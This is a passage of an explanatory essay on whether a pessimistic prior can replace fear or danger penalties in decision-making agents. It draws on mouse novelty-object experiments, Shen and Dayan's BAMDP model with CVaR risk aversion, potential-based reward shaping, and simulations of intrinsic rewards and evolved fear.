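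A pessimistic prior did not reliably substitute for a stricter limit. When Mitta and colleagues allowed diagonal moves, the agent with the weak prior and a 1% limit crossed only 17.6 times in 500 episodes and still entered unsafe squares 14.5 times. The agent with the accurate prior and the stricter limit crossed 430 times and entered unsafe squares 2.2 times.

A strict limit also did harm with the uninformed prior. Tightening the limit from 33% to 1% raised the share of episodes that ended in an unsafe square from 11% to 28%. Every action near danger looked too risky, so the agent picked one at random. If it survived, that action looked the safest, so the agent kept repeating it. In one run, it kept choosing to stay where it was, within sight of an unsafe square, until it slipped.

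This agent wasn't Bayes-optimal, because it didn't plan for what it would learn. But an agent that maximised expected reward under the accurate prior would also have walked beside the unsafe squares whenever doing so saved a step. The reward for crossing was 1 and γ was 0.9, so arriving one step later reduced the expected reward by 10%, while a 1% chance of slipping reduced it by only 1%. With an accurate prior, an agent can judge how large a risk is, but how much risk it accepts depends on the rewards, the discount factor and any limit the designer adds.

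## Whether mice near a novel object behave as the theory predicts

A program's designer can look up its prior and its risk limit and change either separately, but we have to infer an animal's from its behaviour. In *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*, Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022) recorded mice approaching an unfamiliar object in enough detail to attempt this inference. Shen and Dayan then fitted a BAMDP to the recordings and asked whether the mice's caution came from a pessimistic prior or from an aversion to risk.

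### A new object in a familiar arena

Each mouse first spent 25 minutes a day for two days in an empty arena, 60 cm on each side. The experimenters then taped an object to the floor near one corner, usually a toy made of large plastic bricks, and put the mouse back for 25 minutes a day for at least four more days. Before each session they dipped the object in used bedding from the mice's cages. The object held no food and never moved, so it offered the mouse no reward and posed no danger.

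An overhead camera tracked the mouse's nose, ears and tail. A visit began when the nose or tail came within 7 cm of the object. In a "tail-behind" visit, the nose stays closer to the object than the tail throughout, so the mouse is facing the object. In a "tail-exposed" visit, the tail is closer at some point. Akiti and colleagues interpret the tail-behind posture as checking for risk and the tail-exposed posture as engaging with the object.

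All 26 mice in the main group made tail-behind visits during their first ten minutes with the object. Some then began to expose their tails, while others never did. These differences were stable. The time a mouse spent near the object on the first day correlated with its time there on the second (0.87), but not significantly with its time in the same corner before the object arrived. The mice therefore differed in how they responded to the object, not only in how much they liked that corner.

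Another nine mice had met their object at home, for half an hour a day over several days. When they found it in the arena, they also began with their tails behind them, but they soon changed posture and spent more time near the object than nine mice that had never seen it. This comparison is the closest the experiment comes to the test for caution, which is whether an agent would approach at once if it couldn't be harmed. A familiar object should be less interesting to a curious mouse, so curiosity can't easily explain the extra time. The mice with a new object were probably holding back because they didn't know whether it was safe.

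### A separate signal for threat

Akiti and colleagues linked this behaviour to dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps to select actions. In the standard account, dopamine, a chemical messenger released by some neurons, signals whether a reward was better or worse than expected. Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, had found that this account fits the lower part of the striatum but not the tail. New cues produced a strong dopamine response in the tail from the start, but had no effect in the lower part until the mouse had learned that they predicted a reward.

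To find out what the tail signal does, Akiti and colleagues used a toxin to destroy the dopamine neurons that lead to the tail of the striatum in 17 mice, and gave 17 controls the same operation without the toxin. These controls and nine mice that had no operation make up the main group of 26. The toxin-treated mice and the controls both began with tail-behind visits, but the treated mice later exposed their tails more often and spent more time near the object.

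The researchers also measured dopamine in 15 mice. It rose when the mouse was closest to the object and about to retreat. Mice with larger responses spent less time near the object and took longer to expose their tails. After adjusting for the number of earlier visits, the response was related to the mouse's posture on its next visit but not on the current one. This suggests that the signal helps the mouse learn about the object rather than directly making it run away.

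Their model learns to predict threat the way a standard learner predicts reward. It starts with an estimate of how threatening the object is. With each visit, some of that estimate carries back to the moments before contact, so the threat the mouse predicts as it approaches rises at first, although nothing bad has happened. The estimate slowly falls to zero because no harm follows, and the prediction eventually falls with it. If the prediction stays below a fixed threshold, the mouse comes to engage with the object. If it crosses the threshold, the mouse starts to avoid the object and learns nothing more, so it stays afraid. The model also tracks the prediction's uncertainty, and a mouse with a low but uncertain prediction still approaches carefully.

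In this account, the threat prediction is a danger signal separate from reward, and the model contains no reward. But the starting guess works much like a pessimistic prior, because evidence can correct it. Akiti and colleagues' explanation for the guess would also suit a prior. Their explanation is that the brain may have evolved to judge an unknown object by how physically striking it is, because death and serious injury prevent learning.

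It isn't certain that the signal represents danger. Menegas and colleagues found that dopamine in the tail also responded to rewarding and neutral stimuli. Akiti and colleagues offer a second model in which the signal measures how noticeable something is, and only very noticeable things drive the mouse away. Shen and Dayan describe another experiment, in which the link with danger is stronger because mice were actually punished with puffs of air. Mice without these neurons retreated at first, like the others, but they didn't keep retreating and continued to choose the water ports where the puffs occurred.

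### How the model mouse estimates danger

In Shen and Dayan's model, the mouse plans ahead instead of storing a threat value for each moment. It starts in a "nest", which represents everywhere in the arena away from the object. Before it sets out, it has to choose between a cautious visit, which corresponds to the tail-behind posture, and a confident one, which corresponds to the tail-exposed posture. It can stay for two, three or four turns before going home. The mouse also imagines that a predator might detect it during the visit, in which case it either escapes to the nest or dies. The chance of detection is the same for both kinds of visit, but a cautious mouse is more likely to escape.

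The chance of detection rises with each turn, as if the predator were gradually noticing the mouse. Shen and Dayan write the hazard on turn τ as

h_τ = 1 − (1 − θ₂)(1 − θ₃) … (1 − θ_τ)

where each θ is the additional danger from staying one more turn. The first turn is safe. The mouse doesn't know the values of θ, so it has a separate Beta prior for each. Each time it gets through turn 2 undetected, it adds one to the count of safe outcomes for θ₂. When it returns to the nest, the hazard starts again from the beginning, which explains why the mouse makes many short visits instead of one long one.

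Suppose the mouse estimates both θ₂ and θ₃ at 25%. The hazard is then 25% on turn 2 and 44% on turn 3. If the prior for θ₂ is Beta(1, 3), ten safe two-turn visits reduce the hazard on turn 2 to 7%. Short visits can lead to longer ones because they also reduce the hazard on turn 3, in this case to 30%, even though the mouse has never stayed that long.

If the prior for θ₂ is instead Beta(25, 75), the estimate is still 25%, but the mouse is much more certain of it. The same ten visits reduce the hazard only to 23% on turn 2 and 42% on turn 3. Two mice that start with the same estimates can therefore behave very differently an hour later.

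### Curiosity, risk aversion and a short plan

The object provides no food, so Shen and Dayan give the mouse in their model an exploration bonus as a reason to approach. A full Bayesian treatment would instead give the mouse beliefs about what the object might offer and calculate the value of finding out, but they judged that this would take too much computation. The bonus comes from a pool, G, which starts at a size G₀ that varies between mice. Each turn of a confident visit gives the mouse a reward of 1.1 × G/G₀ and removes the same amount from the pool. A cautious turn gives and removes 11% less. The pool also refills at a steady rate, as though the mouse were forgetting what it had learned or expected the object to change.

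The bonus is 1.1 for every mouse on the first turn of a confident visit, because the pool is full. G₀ affects only how long the bonus lasts. With no refilling, the bonus falls to 0.38 after ten confident turns if G₀ = 11, and to 0.66 if G₀ = 22. The mouse also expects some ordinary reward, but expects less as it keeps finding none.

The planner models risk aversion with nested conditional value at risk (CVaR). Before averaging, it multiplies the probabilities of the worst outcomes by up to 1/α, where α is between 0 and 1, so at α = 1 it is risk-neutral. "Nested" means it does this at every step. Suppose the mouse has a 10% chance of being detected and, if detected, a 30% chance of failing to escape, so its chance of death is 3%. At α = 0.5 the planner doubles both probabilities, to 20% and 60%, and acts as if the chance of death were 12%.

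The mouse chooses by searching five steps ahead, just enough to cover the longest visit. A plan this short leaves out most of what the mouse would lose by dying, as with the seed in the crevice.

The model does include a cost of dying. The caption to its state diagram mentions this cost alongside travel costs, but the Methods section gives no value for it. Shen and Dayan also say they didn't explore the cost of an encountered threat. The cost of dying is a danger term only if it is larger than the value of the years of life beyond the five steps. In that case, it affects every version of the model, including the risk-neutral one.

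### Brave and timid mice

Shen and Dayan divided the 26 mice into three groups by how their visits changed over time, then fitted the model to each mouse separately.

| Group | Mice | Visits to the object | Average prior hazard on turn 2 | Prior for longer visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave | 12 | Cautious, then confident, with time near the object later falling | 22% | Low and easy to change |
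| Intermediate | 5 | Cautious, then confident, with no later fall | 26% | Between the other two |
| Timid | 9 | Always cautious, and less frequent later | 28% | High and hard to change |

The estimates for turn 2 are similar in all three groups, so every mouse starts with short, careful visits. The groups differ mainly in their priors for later turns and in how quickly those priors change. A brave mouse soon learns that short visits are safe, stays longer and switches to confident visits, which satisfy its curiosity faster. It then visits less often because the bonus has run down.

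A timid mouse uses up its curiosity before it has changed its mind about the danger. It returns occasionally because its curiosity recovers, but its visits are too short and too few for it to learn much. Shen and Dayan call this self-censoring. A self-censoring mouse resembles the one that refuses a safe burrow forever, but it keeps collecting a little evidence.

They predict that even the most timid mouse would eventually make confident visits, because it only ever sees safe outcomes, but this could take a very long time. The experiment was too short to test this. Their equation also implies that some of the pessimism would remain after any number of short visits. Two-turn visits can reduce the hazard on turn 2 towards zero, but they can't reduce the hazard on turn 3 below the mouse's prior estimate of θ₃. A mouse that believed θ₃ to be high could lose its fear of short visits and still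 never stay for a third turn. Forcing it to stay near the object should correct the belief much faster.

The two models explain timid mice differently. In Akiti and colleagues' model, the threat the mouse predicts while approaching rises over the early visits until the mouse stops coming. In Shen and Dayan's model, the mouse's estimate of the danger falls from the first visit onwards, but its interest in the object falls faster. Nobody has compared the two models directly on the same measurements. Shen and Dayan explain in their reply to the reviewers that their model covers the length and frequency of visits as well as the mouse's posture, which the earlier model doesn't.

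### Pessimism or risk aversion

Shen and Dayan couldn't tell whether a mouse was timid because it believed the danger was high or because it gave extra weight to bad outcomes. For timid mice, a higher hazard prior with less risk aversion fitted the data as well as a lower prior with more risk aversion. In the earlier example, a mouse with α = 0.5 and a 10% estimate of detection acts as if its chance of dying were 12%. A risk-neutral mouse that estimates detection at 40% would act the same way, because 40% of 30% is also 12%.

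They then removed each component in turn. The model fitted the full range of behaviour just as well when they fixed α at 1 for every mouse and let only the hazard priors, the bonus pool and its refill rate vary. It fitted less well when they gave every mouse the same hazard prior and let α differ. Some mice stay for three turns but never four, which requires a prior with a sharp rise in danger at turn 4. Lowering α doesn't produce that pattern, but delays the switch to confident visits and eventually makes the model mouse timid.

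This result favours the prior over the risk-averse objective, but Shen and Dayan report both tests in the text without showing the data, so a reader can't see how good either fit was. The hazard priors also have six adjustable numbers per mouse, while risk aversion has one. Some of the advantage may come from that flexibility, although the priors' explanation of the three-turn mice doesn't depend on it.

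The experiment was also badly suited to separating the effect of a prior from that of risk aversion. Learning the true odds cancels the effect of a prior but not of risk aversion, and that difference would be visible only if some danger remained. This object posed no danger, so a mouse that kept visiting would come to estimate the hazard at almost zero, and its behavior would change very little even if risk aversion doubled that estimate. Shen and Dayan write that they had expected the mice's growing familiarity with the object to separate the two explanations, but they now think it would take a series of different environments.

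Shen and Dayan also tested their fitting method on simulated mice whose settings they knew. It recovered the size of the bonus pool and the refill rate well, but its average estimates of risk aversion and most of the hazard priors were poor. It was better at estimating how easily a prior could change, which is useful because the timid mice differed from the brave ones partly in how slowly their beliefs changed.

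### What the familiar object adds

The nine mice that already knew their object provide a partial check, because we know something about their beliefs independently of the model. They had spent hours with the object and nothing had happened, so a sensible hazard prior should be lower and more certain. Eight of the nine behaved like brave mice and one like an intermediate mouse. Shen and Dayan compared them with 11 brave mice from the main group (elsewhere they count 12) and found that the fitted hazard priors were lower and more certain. For three of the nine, the prior hazard was nearly zero. The bonus pool was also smaller, as it should be for an object that was no longer very interesting.

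In the fit, these mice were also less risk-averse than the brave mice in the main group. This is hard to believe if risk aversion is a lasting trait, since encountering a toy at home shouldn't change it. Shen and Dayan call the result surprising and say they can't confirm it, because a change in risk aversion can offset a change in the prior when the model is fitted. The simplest explanation is that α partly reflects the difference in belief. If so, its values for the timid mice may also partly reflect pessimism.

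### What a good fit leaves open

The risk-neutral fit shows that differences in belief are enough to reproduce how these mice behaved, given the rest of the model. It doesn't show that the mice had no danger term, because the model still included a penalty for dying. Shen and Dayan didn't report a version in which death only ended future reward and the model planned far enough ahead to include that reward. That version would be a better test of the claim that expected reward is enough.

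The fit is also less impressive than it sounds, because the full model has nine adjustable parameters for each mouse, and Shen and Dayan fitted it to only five measurements for a brave mouse and four for any other. They measured the times at which behaviour changed, the average length of visits and the ratio of visit frequencies. Without risk aversion, the model still has eight parameters. It also uses two different time scales. One turn represents 30 seconds when the model predicts changes in behaviour over a session, but an extra turn at the object represents only 1.5 seconds.

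The model also fails to match some of the mice's behavior. A few mice made shorter visits later on, but the model's visits can only get longer or stay the same length. Its visits can become less frequent but not more frequent, so when an intermediate mouse visited more often after becoming confident, Shen and Dayan fitted it as though the frequency hadn't changed.

The behaviour it predicts isn't fully Bayes-optimal either. The modelled mouse plans for what it will learn about the hazard, at least within five steps, but its curiosity comes from a hand-chosen bonus that determines when it loses interest. The explanation of timid behaviour depends on that timing, since a timid mouse stops learning because its curiosity runs out first. A mouse that calculated the true value of finding out more might keep visiting for longer or give up sooner.

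Even a perfect fit between the theory and the behaviour wouldn't show how a mouse makes its decisions. One reviewer noted that the original experiment never showed that mice carry out the theory's complex calculations. Shen and Dayan agreed that a mouse could behave in exactly the same way by following habits, without working out any probabilities at the time. Evolution or earlier experience could have shaped those habits. Shen and Dayan suggest that the dopamine signal might set the mouse's prior over hazards or the penalty it attaches to a threat, and only the penalty could be a danger term.

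Animals can also avoid unfamiliar things for reasons unrelated to danger. People in one experiment avoided uncertain options that couldn't hurt them, apparently to save mental effort, which isn't caution in the sense used here. Saving effort might explain why some mice visited the object less often, but it doesn't easily explain their posture. Shen and Dayan suggest that a tail-behind visit takes more mental effort than a tail-exposed one, because the mouse has to watch for predators while it inspects the object.

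## Whether a prior can do the work of fear

Either pessimism or risk aversion could explain why some of the mice were timid. If a change in belief can always produce the same behaviour as fear, perhaps an agent doesn't need fear.

### The replacement argument

The argument that fear is dispensable has two premises. The first is that fear changes what an animal does, for example by keeping a mouse out of a burrow. The second is that for any such behaviour, there is some prior under which it earns the most expected reward, so a fearless agent with that prior would do the same. A designer or natural selection could therefore supply the prior instead of fear.

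*Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* suggests that we can treat cost functions as priors, and that natural selection supplies the innate priors. A cost function measures how bad each outcome is, so it is a reward function with the sign reversed. The paper cites the complete class theorem, under which every admissible decision rule is Bayes-optimal for at least one prior and cost function. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible world and better in some.

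The theorem allows both the prior and the cost function to vary, so the cost function could still encode fear. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior removes this possibility because it can make any policy optimal over a finite lifetime without changing the rewards. The second premise is therefore true.

Every behaviour is optimal under some prior, so finding a prior that makes caution optimal does not show that fear does nothing useful. Some prior makes it optimal for a mouse to enter every burrow, and another makes it optimal to enter only on odd-numbered days. We could replace hunger in the same way, by giving a mouse that gets no reward from food the belief that it will lose something else whenever it skips a meal, but nobody would conclude from this that hunger does nothing useful.

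The word "prior" also changes meaning during this argument. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* describes cost functions as a fixed attribute of the agent, in contrast to the priors it acquires through experience. A belief that no evidence can change, and whose role is to steer action, works like a cost function even if we call it a prior.

To usefully replace fear, a prior would have to match it in many situations, including after the agent has seen new evidence. The agent would also have to be able to plan with the prior.

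### Different mice at the same threshold

At γ = 0.99, the mouse from the earlier burrow example is undecided about entering when it puts the risk of death at 28%. Suppose another mouse puts the risk at only 10%, but dying in the burrow costs it an extra penalty of D meals. For a believed risk p, entering is worth (1 − p) × 139.2 − pD and staying is worth 100. The two are equal when

D = 39.2/p − 139.2

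At p = 10%, D is about 253 meals. A mouse that believed the risk was 20% would need a penalty of only 57 meals to be undecided, while one that believed it was 1% would need 3,781. Every pair of risk and penalty on this curve leads to the same choice, so we can't tell which pair a mouse has by watching it hesitate between the burrow and home.

Timing how long the mouse waits at the entrance may also fail to show whether its caution comes from a stronger belief in danger or a larger penalty. Suppose the mouse can listen, and a lethal occupant has a 50% chance of making a noise at each step. The mouse with the 28% belief and the mouse with the 10% belief and the penalty of 253 both listen for up to four steps and enter if all are silent, even though the first then estimates its remaining risk at 2.4% and the second at 0.7%.

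Studies of perception have a similar problem. In a typical task, a person sees a tilted bar and reports its angle. A Bayesian model explains the answers with a prior over angles and a loss function, which states how much errors of different sizes matter. *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception* (Hahn, Wang and Wei, 2026) proves that if sensory noise is small and always the same, a change in the prior can cancel a change in the loss function. In a simulation with 10,000 trials, models with the wrong loss function fitted as well as the model with the right one, but recovered the wrong prior. Varying the noise between trials, for example by showing the bar for different lengths of time, usually identifies both the prior and the loss function.

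An experiment with burrows also needs a second condition. The table compares three mice that are undecided at first. The pessimistic mouse believes the risk is 28% and has no penalty. The death-averse mouse believes it is 10% and has a penalty of 253 meals for dying. The burrow-averse mouse believes the burrow is perfectly safe, but loses 39.2 meals' worth of reward whenever it enters a burrow. Each value is the number of meals the mouse expects to gain by entering instead of staying.

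| Change | Pessimistic | Death-averse | Burrow-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The mouse learns that the risk is 10% | +25.3 | 0 | −13.9 |
| The mouse learns that the burrow is safe | +39.2 | +39.2 | 0 |
| All food doubles, at home and in the burrow | 0 | +25.3 | +39.2 |

Evidence of safety removes the pessimistic mouse's reluctance. The death-averse mouse keeps its penalty on death but multiplies it by the risk it believes in, so the penalty has no effect once the risk seems to be zero. The burrow-averse mouse's penalty is on the burrow itself and applies however safe the burrow is, so no amount of safe experience changes its choice.

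Doubling the food makes the mice behave differently, though it doesn't change what they know about the danger. The pessimistic mouse remains undecided because the loss from death and the value of a store both double. The other two have fixed penalties that are now small compared with the food, so they go in.

### CVaR as a change in the odds

Risk aversion can also look like pessimism, because CVaR is an ordinary average taken with altered probabilities. To calculate CVaR at level α, we divide each outcome's probability by α, starting with the worst, until the total reaches 1. The last outcome included gets only enough probability to bring the total to 1, and all better outcomes get zero.

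For the burrow with a 10% risk of death, a mouse is undecided when α is about 0.874.

| Outcome | Value in meals | Actual probability | Probability after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0 | 10% | 11.4% |
| Empty burrow | 99 | 72% | 82.4% |
| Store | 300 | 18% | 6.2% |

A mouse that believed the probabilities in the last column and maximised its average reward would make the same choice. The reweighting mainly cuts the chance of finding a store, by two-thirds, and barely changes the risk of death.

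This mouse is still cautious in the sense used here. If we move the 10% probability from death to an empty burrow, entering is worth about 111 meals by the mouse's measure, so it goes in. But at α = 0.8 the store gets no weight, and the mouse stays at home even if the burrow can't kill it, because it would lose one meal if the burrow were empty. Strong risk aversion can therefore keep an animal at home for reasons unrelated to death.

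A single prior can't reproduce CVaR across different choices. Suppose the mouse knows there is one snake in the field, either in the burrow or at the seed patch. A risk-averse mouse gives extra weight to the snake being in whichever place it is evaluating. The probabilities a prior assigns to the two places must add up to 100%, so it can't exaggerate both dangers at once.

Shen and Dayan also note that a prior affects an agent's response only to risks it is unsure about, while CVaR also affects its response to risks with known probabilities. If a mouse knows that a roof falls in on one visit in ten, risk aversion still changes how it treats the roof, while pessimism about snakes does not.

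CVaR also depends on the prior to make an agent avoid danger. If the prior gives death zero probability, dividing by α still leaves zero, so even a very risk-averse mouse can enter a lethal burrow without taking death into account.

### Penalties as corrections to beliefs

The two-part division of value that Lidayan and colleagues apply to bonuses also connects penalties with priors. After a history h of observations, the best achievable value of a physical state s is

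V*(s, h) = [V*(s, h) − V*(s, h₀)] + V*(s, h₀)

where h₀ is the history before the agent has learned anything. They call the part in brackets the value of information and the last term the value of opportunity.

Suppose a mouse stands at the entrance to a burrow that has a 10% chance of being lethal, and its position is worth 125.3 meals. Learning that the burrow isn't lethal would raise that value to 139.2, so the information would be worth 13.9 meals. Learning that it is lethal would lower the value to 100, so the information would be worth −25.3 meals. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 10 meals, which is what the mouse would give up to find out for certain whether the burrow is lethal.

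Penalties for risky states correct an agent that initially overestimates the value of opportunity in those states. The examples from Lidayan and colleagues include a robot that doesn't yet know that an icy cliff edge is dangerous, and a driverless car that doesn't expect trouble near erratic vehicles. A penalty for unpredictable situations can make the car turn back before it has an accident. Designers use such penalties partly because this kind of knowledge is hard to build into a neural network before training.

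On this account, a fear penalty substitutes for a missing belief and can be wrong, as beliefs can. If the car's penalty also counts changing advertisements as unpredictable, the car will avoid Times Square even when driving there is safe. An agent penalized for surprise may stare at a wall even in a safe environment.

Whether a penalty changes the optimal policy depends on its form. A potential φ assigns a number to each history, and so to each combination of situation and knowledge. A potential-based reward is the change in that number from one step to the next:

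F = γφ(new) − φ(old)

Suppose φ is −50 inside the burrow and 0 everywhere else, and γ = 0.99. The mouse loses 49.5 when it enters. If it leaves on the next step, it gains 50, which is 49.5 when discounted back to the time of entry, so the visit doesn't change its total. If it stays, it gains 0.5 per step from then on, which also adds up to 49.5 after discounting. In general, the intermediate terms cancel and every policy's total changes by the same amount, −φ(h₀), so the best policy stays the best.

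Lidayan and colleagues proved that this holds for Bayes-adaptive problems, where the potential can depend on everything the agent has seen. They also proved that any added reward without this form makes the original Bayes-optimal policy suboptimal in some problem.

The condition looks strange if the mouse dies in the burrow, because the penalty then cancels only if the dead mouse keeps receiving 0.5 per step forever. If those rewards stop at death, dying lowers the total by an extra 49.5, and the penalty can change the optimal policy. When an episode ends early, Lidayan and colleagues add all the remaining reward on the final step, which would cancel the whole penalty at the moment of death.

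Nothing offsets the death-averse mouse's penalty of 253. At a true risk of 10%, entering would bring it 25.3 more meals on average than staying, yet it has no preference. With a slightly larger penalty, it would stay and lose those meals. An exact planner with an accurate prior and complete rewards therefore gains nothing from a danger term. A potential-based term leaves its policy as good as before, and any other term cannot improve it and may make it worse.

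A planner that looks only a few steps ahead can benefit greatly from a potential of 100 for being alive and 0 for being dead. This potential has the same effect as the default values that kept a one-step planner from taking the risky seed in the crevice.

The potential has to be good, though. Lidayan and colleagues bound how much reward an agent can lose if it plans k steps ahead with a potential. For a mouse that plans five steps ahead, with a potential of up to 100 and rewards of up to 3 meals, the bound is about 755 meals. That is more than twice what any mouse could earn in its lifetime, so a short-sighted planner with a bad potential has essentially no guarantee.

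One test of the idea used two slot machines, one of which paid out 10% of the time and the other 90%. An agent had ten tries, and training had to find a good strategy for using them. An added reward was based on how often the agent had used whichever machine paid out first. In potential-based form, this reward sped up training, and the agent still reached the best strategy. When the reward was the count itself, the agent kept using the first machine that paid out, even if it was the 10% machine. These results support the theory of shaping, but the test had no lethal states, so it doesn't show how well a fear penalty would work.

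### When the agent can't plan perfectly

The first argument for keeping a danger term is that real agents can't solve the Bellman equation over beliefs. Changing the reward is much easier, and Sorg and colleagues note in their work on variance bonuses that it can greatly influence behaviour without adding much computation.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which rewards evolution should give a learner. They separated fitness, which measures how well the learner does, from reward, which it learns to pursue. The best reward function is the one that leads a particular kind of learner to the highest average fitness across the environments it might face.

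In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step it wasn't hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but the agent couldn't eat while it was thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions with a simple learning rule. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on fitness alone included a penalty for being thirsty. The best penalty was only 0.04, and a much larger one lowered fitness because the agent spent too much time near the water.

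A perfect planner would drink without the penalty, because it could work out that water lets it eat. The learner had to discover this link by trial and error, and an immediate penalty helped it do so. Fear could help in the same way, by penalizing a dark entrance before the animal has worked out what it might lose there. The link between the entrance and the loss is even harder to learn when the loss is death, since the animal gets no second trial.

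Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, studied agents with several kinds of limitation. One agent searched for worms in three corridors and could plan only a certain number of steps ahead. An added reward for actions it hadn't taken recently helped most at intermediate planning depths, in some cases as much as two more steps of planning. Once the agent could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to find a worm from anywhere, the added reward no longer helped. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, an agent with no limits wouldn't gain from rewards that differ from its designer's goals.

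Another of their experiments is closer to fear. The shortest route to the food led through a dark room that covered two squares, and the agent couldn't tell which one it was in. So its model of the room was wrong, and it kept walking in and out on the same side, expecting to come out on the other.

| Agent in the dark-room world | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Random movement | 4.4 |
| Rewarded only for eating | 13.8 |
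| Also penalised for places it modelled badly | 89.5 |
| Best policy that avoids the room | 90.3 |

With the penalty, the agent went around the room and ate more than six times as many worms. The same rewards worked nearly as well in another world, where a fan blew the agent back. The penalty resembles a fear of places the agent doesn't understand. It helped because the agent couldn't represent what was wrong with its model, so no prior over the worlds it could represent would have fixed the problem. The agent also needed a small reward for trying unfamiliar actions, because at the start it modelled every place badly.

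Speed is another limitation. Suppose a shadow passes over the mouse, with a 5% chance that it is a hawk. If the mouse flees at once, it is safe but loses one meal. If it stops to check, a real hawk has a 20% chance of killing it, which is equivalent to losing 100 meals. Stopping therefore loses 1.04 meals on average, with 1 from the risk of death and 0.04 from the times when the mouse survives a hawk and has to flee. This is more than the one meal lost by fleeing at once, so the mouse should run immediately. The case for running is stronger at any higher probability of a hawk.

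In this calculation, the only penalty for death is the meals the mouse would lose. An animal can't do the calculation while the hawk is diving, but evolution or earlier learning could have stored the answer as a reflex, like the habits that may have guided the mice near the new object. That reflex could have come from a prior and expected reward alone.

### When the prior is wrong or life is worth more

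A danger term could also protect an agent from a mistaken prior. Suppose the mouse always believes the risk is 5%. In some fields the risk is 5%, and entering brings the mouse 32.2 more meals than staying. In others the risk is 40%, and entering brings it 16.5 fewer meals than staying. A penalty of just over 645 meals would keep the mouse at home in both.

That penalty is worthwhile only if more than 66% of fields are the dangerous kind. At 66%, the average risk is 28%, which is the threshold for a mouse with an accurate prior and no penalty. A designer who knows the mixture should therefore put it into the prior. The mouse would make the same first choice, and it could also learn which kind of field it was in.

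Penalties are more useful when nobody can estimate how wrong the prior is. Shen and Dayan suggest that risk-averse individuals may do better than risk-neutral ones in environments with "unknown unknowns". But if the agent thinks death is impossible, a penalty for dying has no more effect than CVaR. A penalty for something the agent can perceive, such as a dark hole or a looming shape, works whatever the agent believes. The crudest kind of fear therefore protects best against a badly wrong prior, but it also causes many needless retreats.

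Survival may also matter for reasons beyond the agent's future meals. Suppose the mouse has pups that will die without it, and that their lives are worth 253 meals. The penalty then represents a real loss, and the mouse's rewards would be incomplete if they omitted it.

A pessimistic prior could imitate a mouse's concern for its pups in one situation but not in others, because a false belief about risk and a value placed on the pups lead to different choices when the stakes change. At a true risk of 10%, a mouse that ignores its pups but believes the risk is 30% stays at home. So does a mouse that has the right belief and values its pups at a little more than 253 meals. If all food doubles, entering becomes worthwhile for the mouse that values its pups, but the pessimistic mouse still stays at home.

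The same is true of a robot whose owner would have to pay for a replacement, or of anyone who thinks a life has worth beyond the rewards it contains. An agent can learn from evidence about burrows how likely it is to die, but not how much its death matters. This is the clearest case in which a prior can't replace a danger term, although a defender of the replacement argument could reply that a complete reward function would already include the value of survival.

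### Fear as a stored prior

Defenders of the prior can also answer the arguments from limited computation and speed. An innate fear of predators contains information that ancestors gained through other animals' deaths. Evolution might store that information as a reward because a simple learner can use it in that form. Fear would then be one way of storing a prior rather than an alternative to one.

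In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) simulated this kind of inheritance. Up to 450 prey and 50 predators moved around a walled arena. Each animal inherited four numbers that set its rewards for eating, moving, seeing prey and seeing predators. Every newborn started with a random neural network, so it had to learn how to act from its rewards rather than inheriting its parent's behaviour. The main simulations covered about 500 generations of prey.

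Prey often evolved a negative reward for seeing predators, and it was more negative when predators had larger mouths and could catch prey more easily. But in two of the five main runs, most prey evolved a positive reward for seeing predators, along with a strong attraction to other prey. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups made individual avoidance less necessary. In another run, a lineage that stayed in larger groups coexisted with a more solitary one that turned away from predators more sharply.

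In a separate simulation, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with fixed pits that took away 10 units of energy, when a typical animal needed 10 to 20 to survive. Fear of the pits didn't evolve. They conclude that active hunting was important for the evolution of fear. However, unlike predators, the pits didn't chase the animals or kill them outright, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

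Kanagawa and Doya argue that an innate fear of predators is necessary because individuals can't learn from their own deaths. Some inherited information is clearly necessary, but their simulation couldn't test whether it has to take the form of fear. The prey inherited only rewards, so any inherited information about predators had to be encoded in those rewards. A fair test would compare these prey with others that inherit beliefs about what predators do and the ability to plan using those beliefs.

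Singh and colleagues propose that inherited rewards capture what is true across all the environments a species faces, while each individual learns what is particular to its own. This fits the idea of a stored prior. In their simulation, a thirsty agent couldn't eat in any environment, and the best rewards reflected that rule. The locations of food and water varied, so each agent had to learn them.

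The two forms of storage get their information from the same source, but an animal can revise a belief during its life, whereas an inherited reward changes only over generations. Kanagawa and Doya mention Darwin's observation that Galápagos finches, which had evolved without predators, weren't afraid of people. A lineage can lose a fear it no longer needs. If a mouse born soon after the snakes had left its field inherited a belief about snakes, it could relax after enough safe visits to burrows. If it inherited a dislike of burrows themselves, that dislike would put it at a disadvantage all its life, and only its descendants could lose it.
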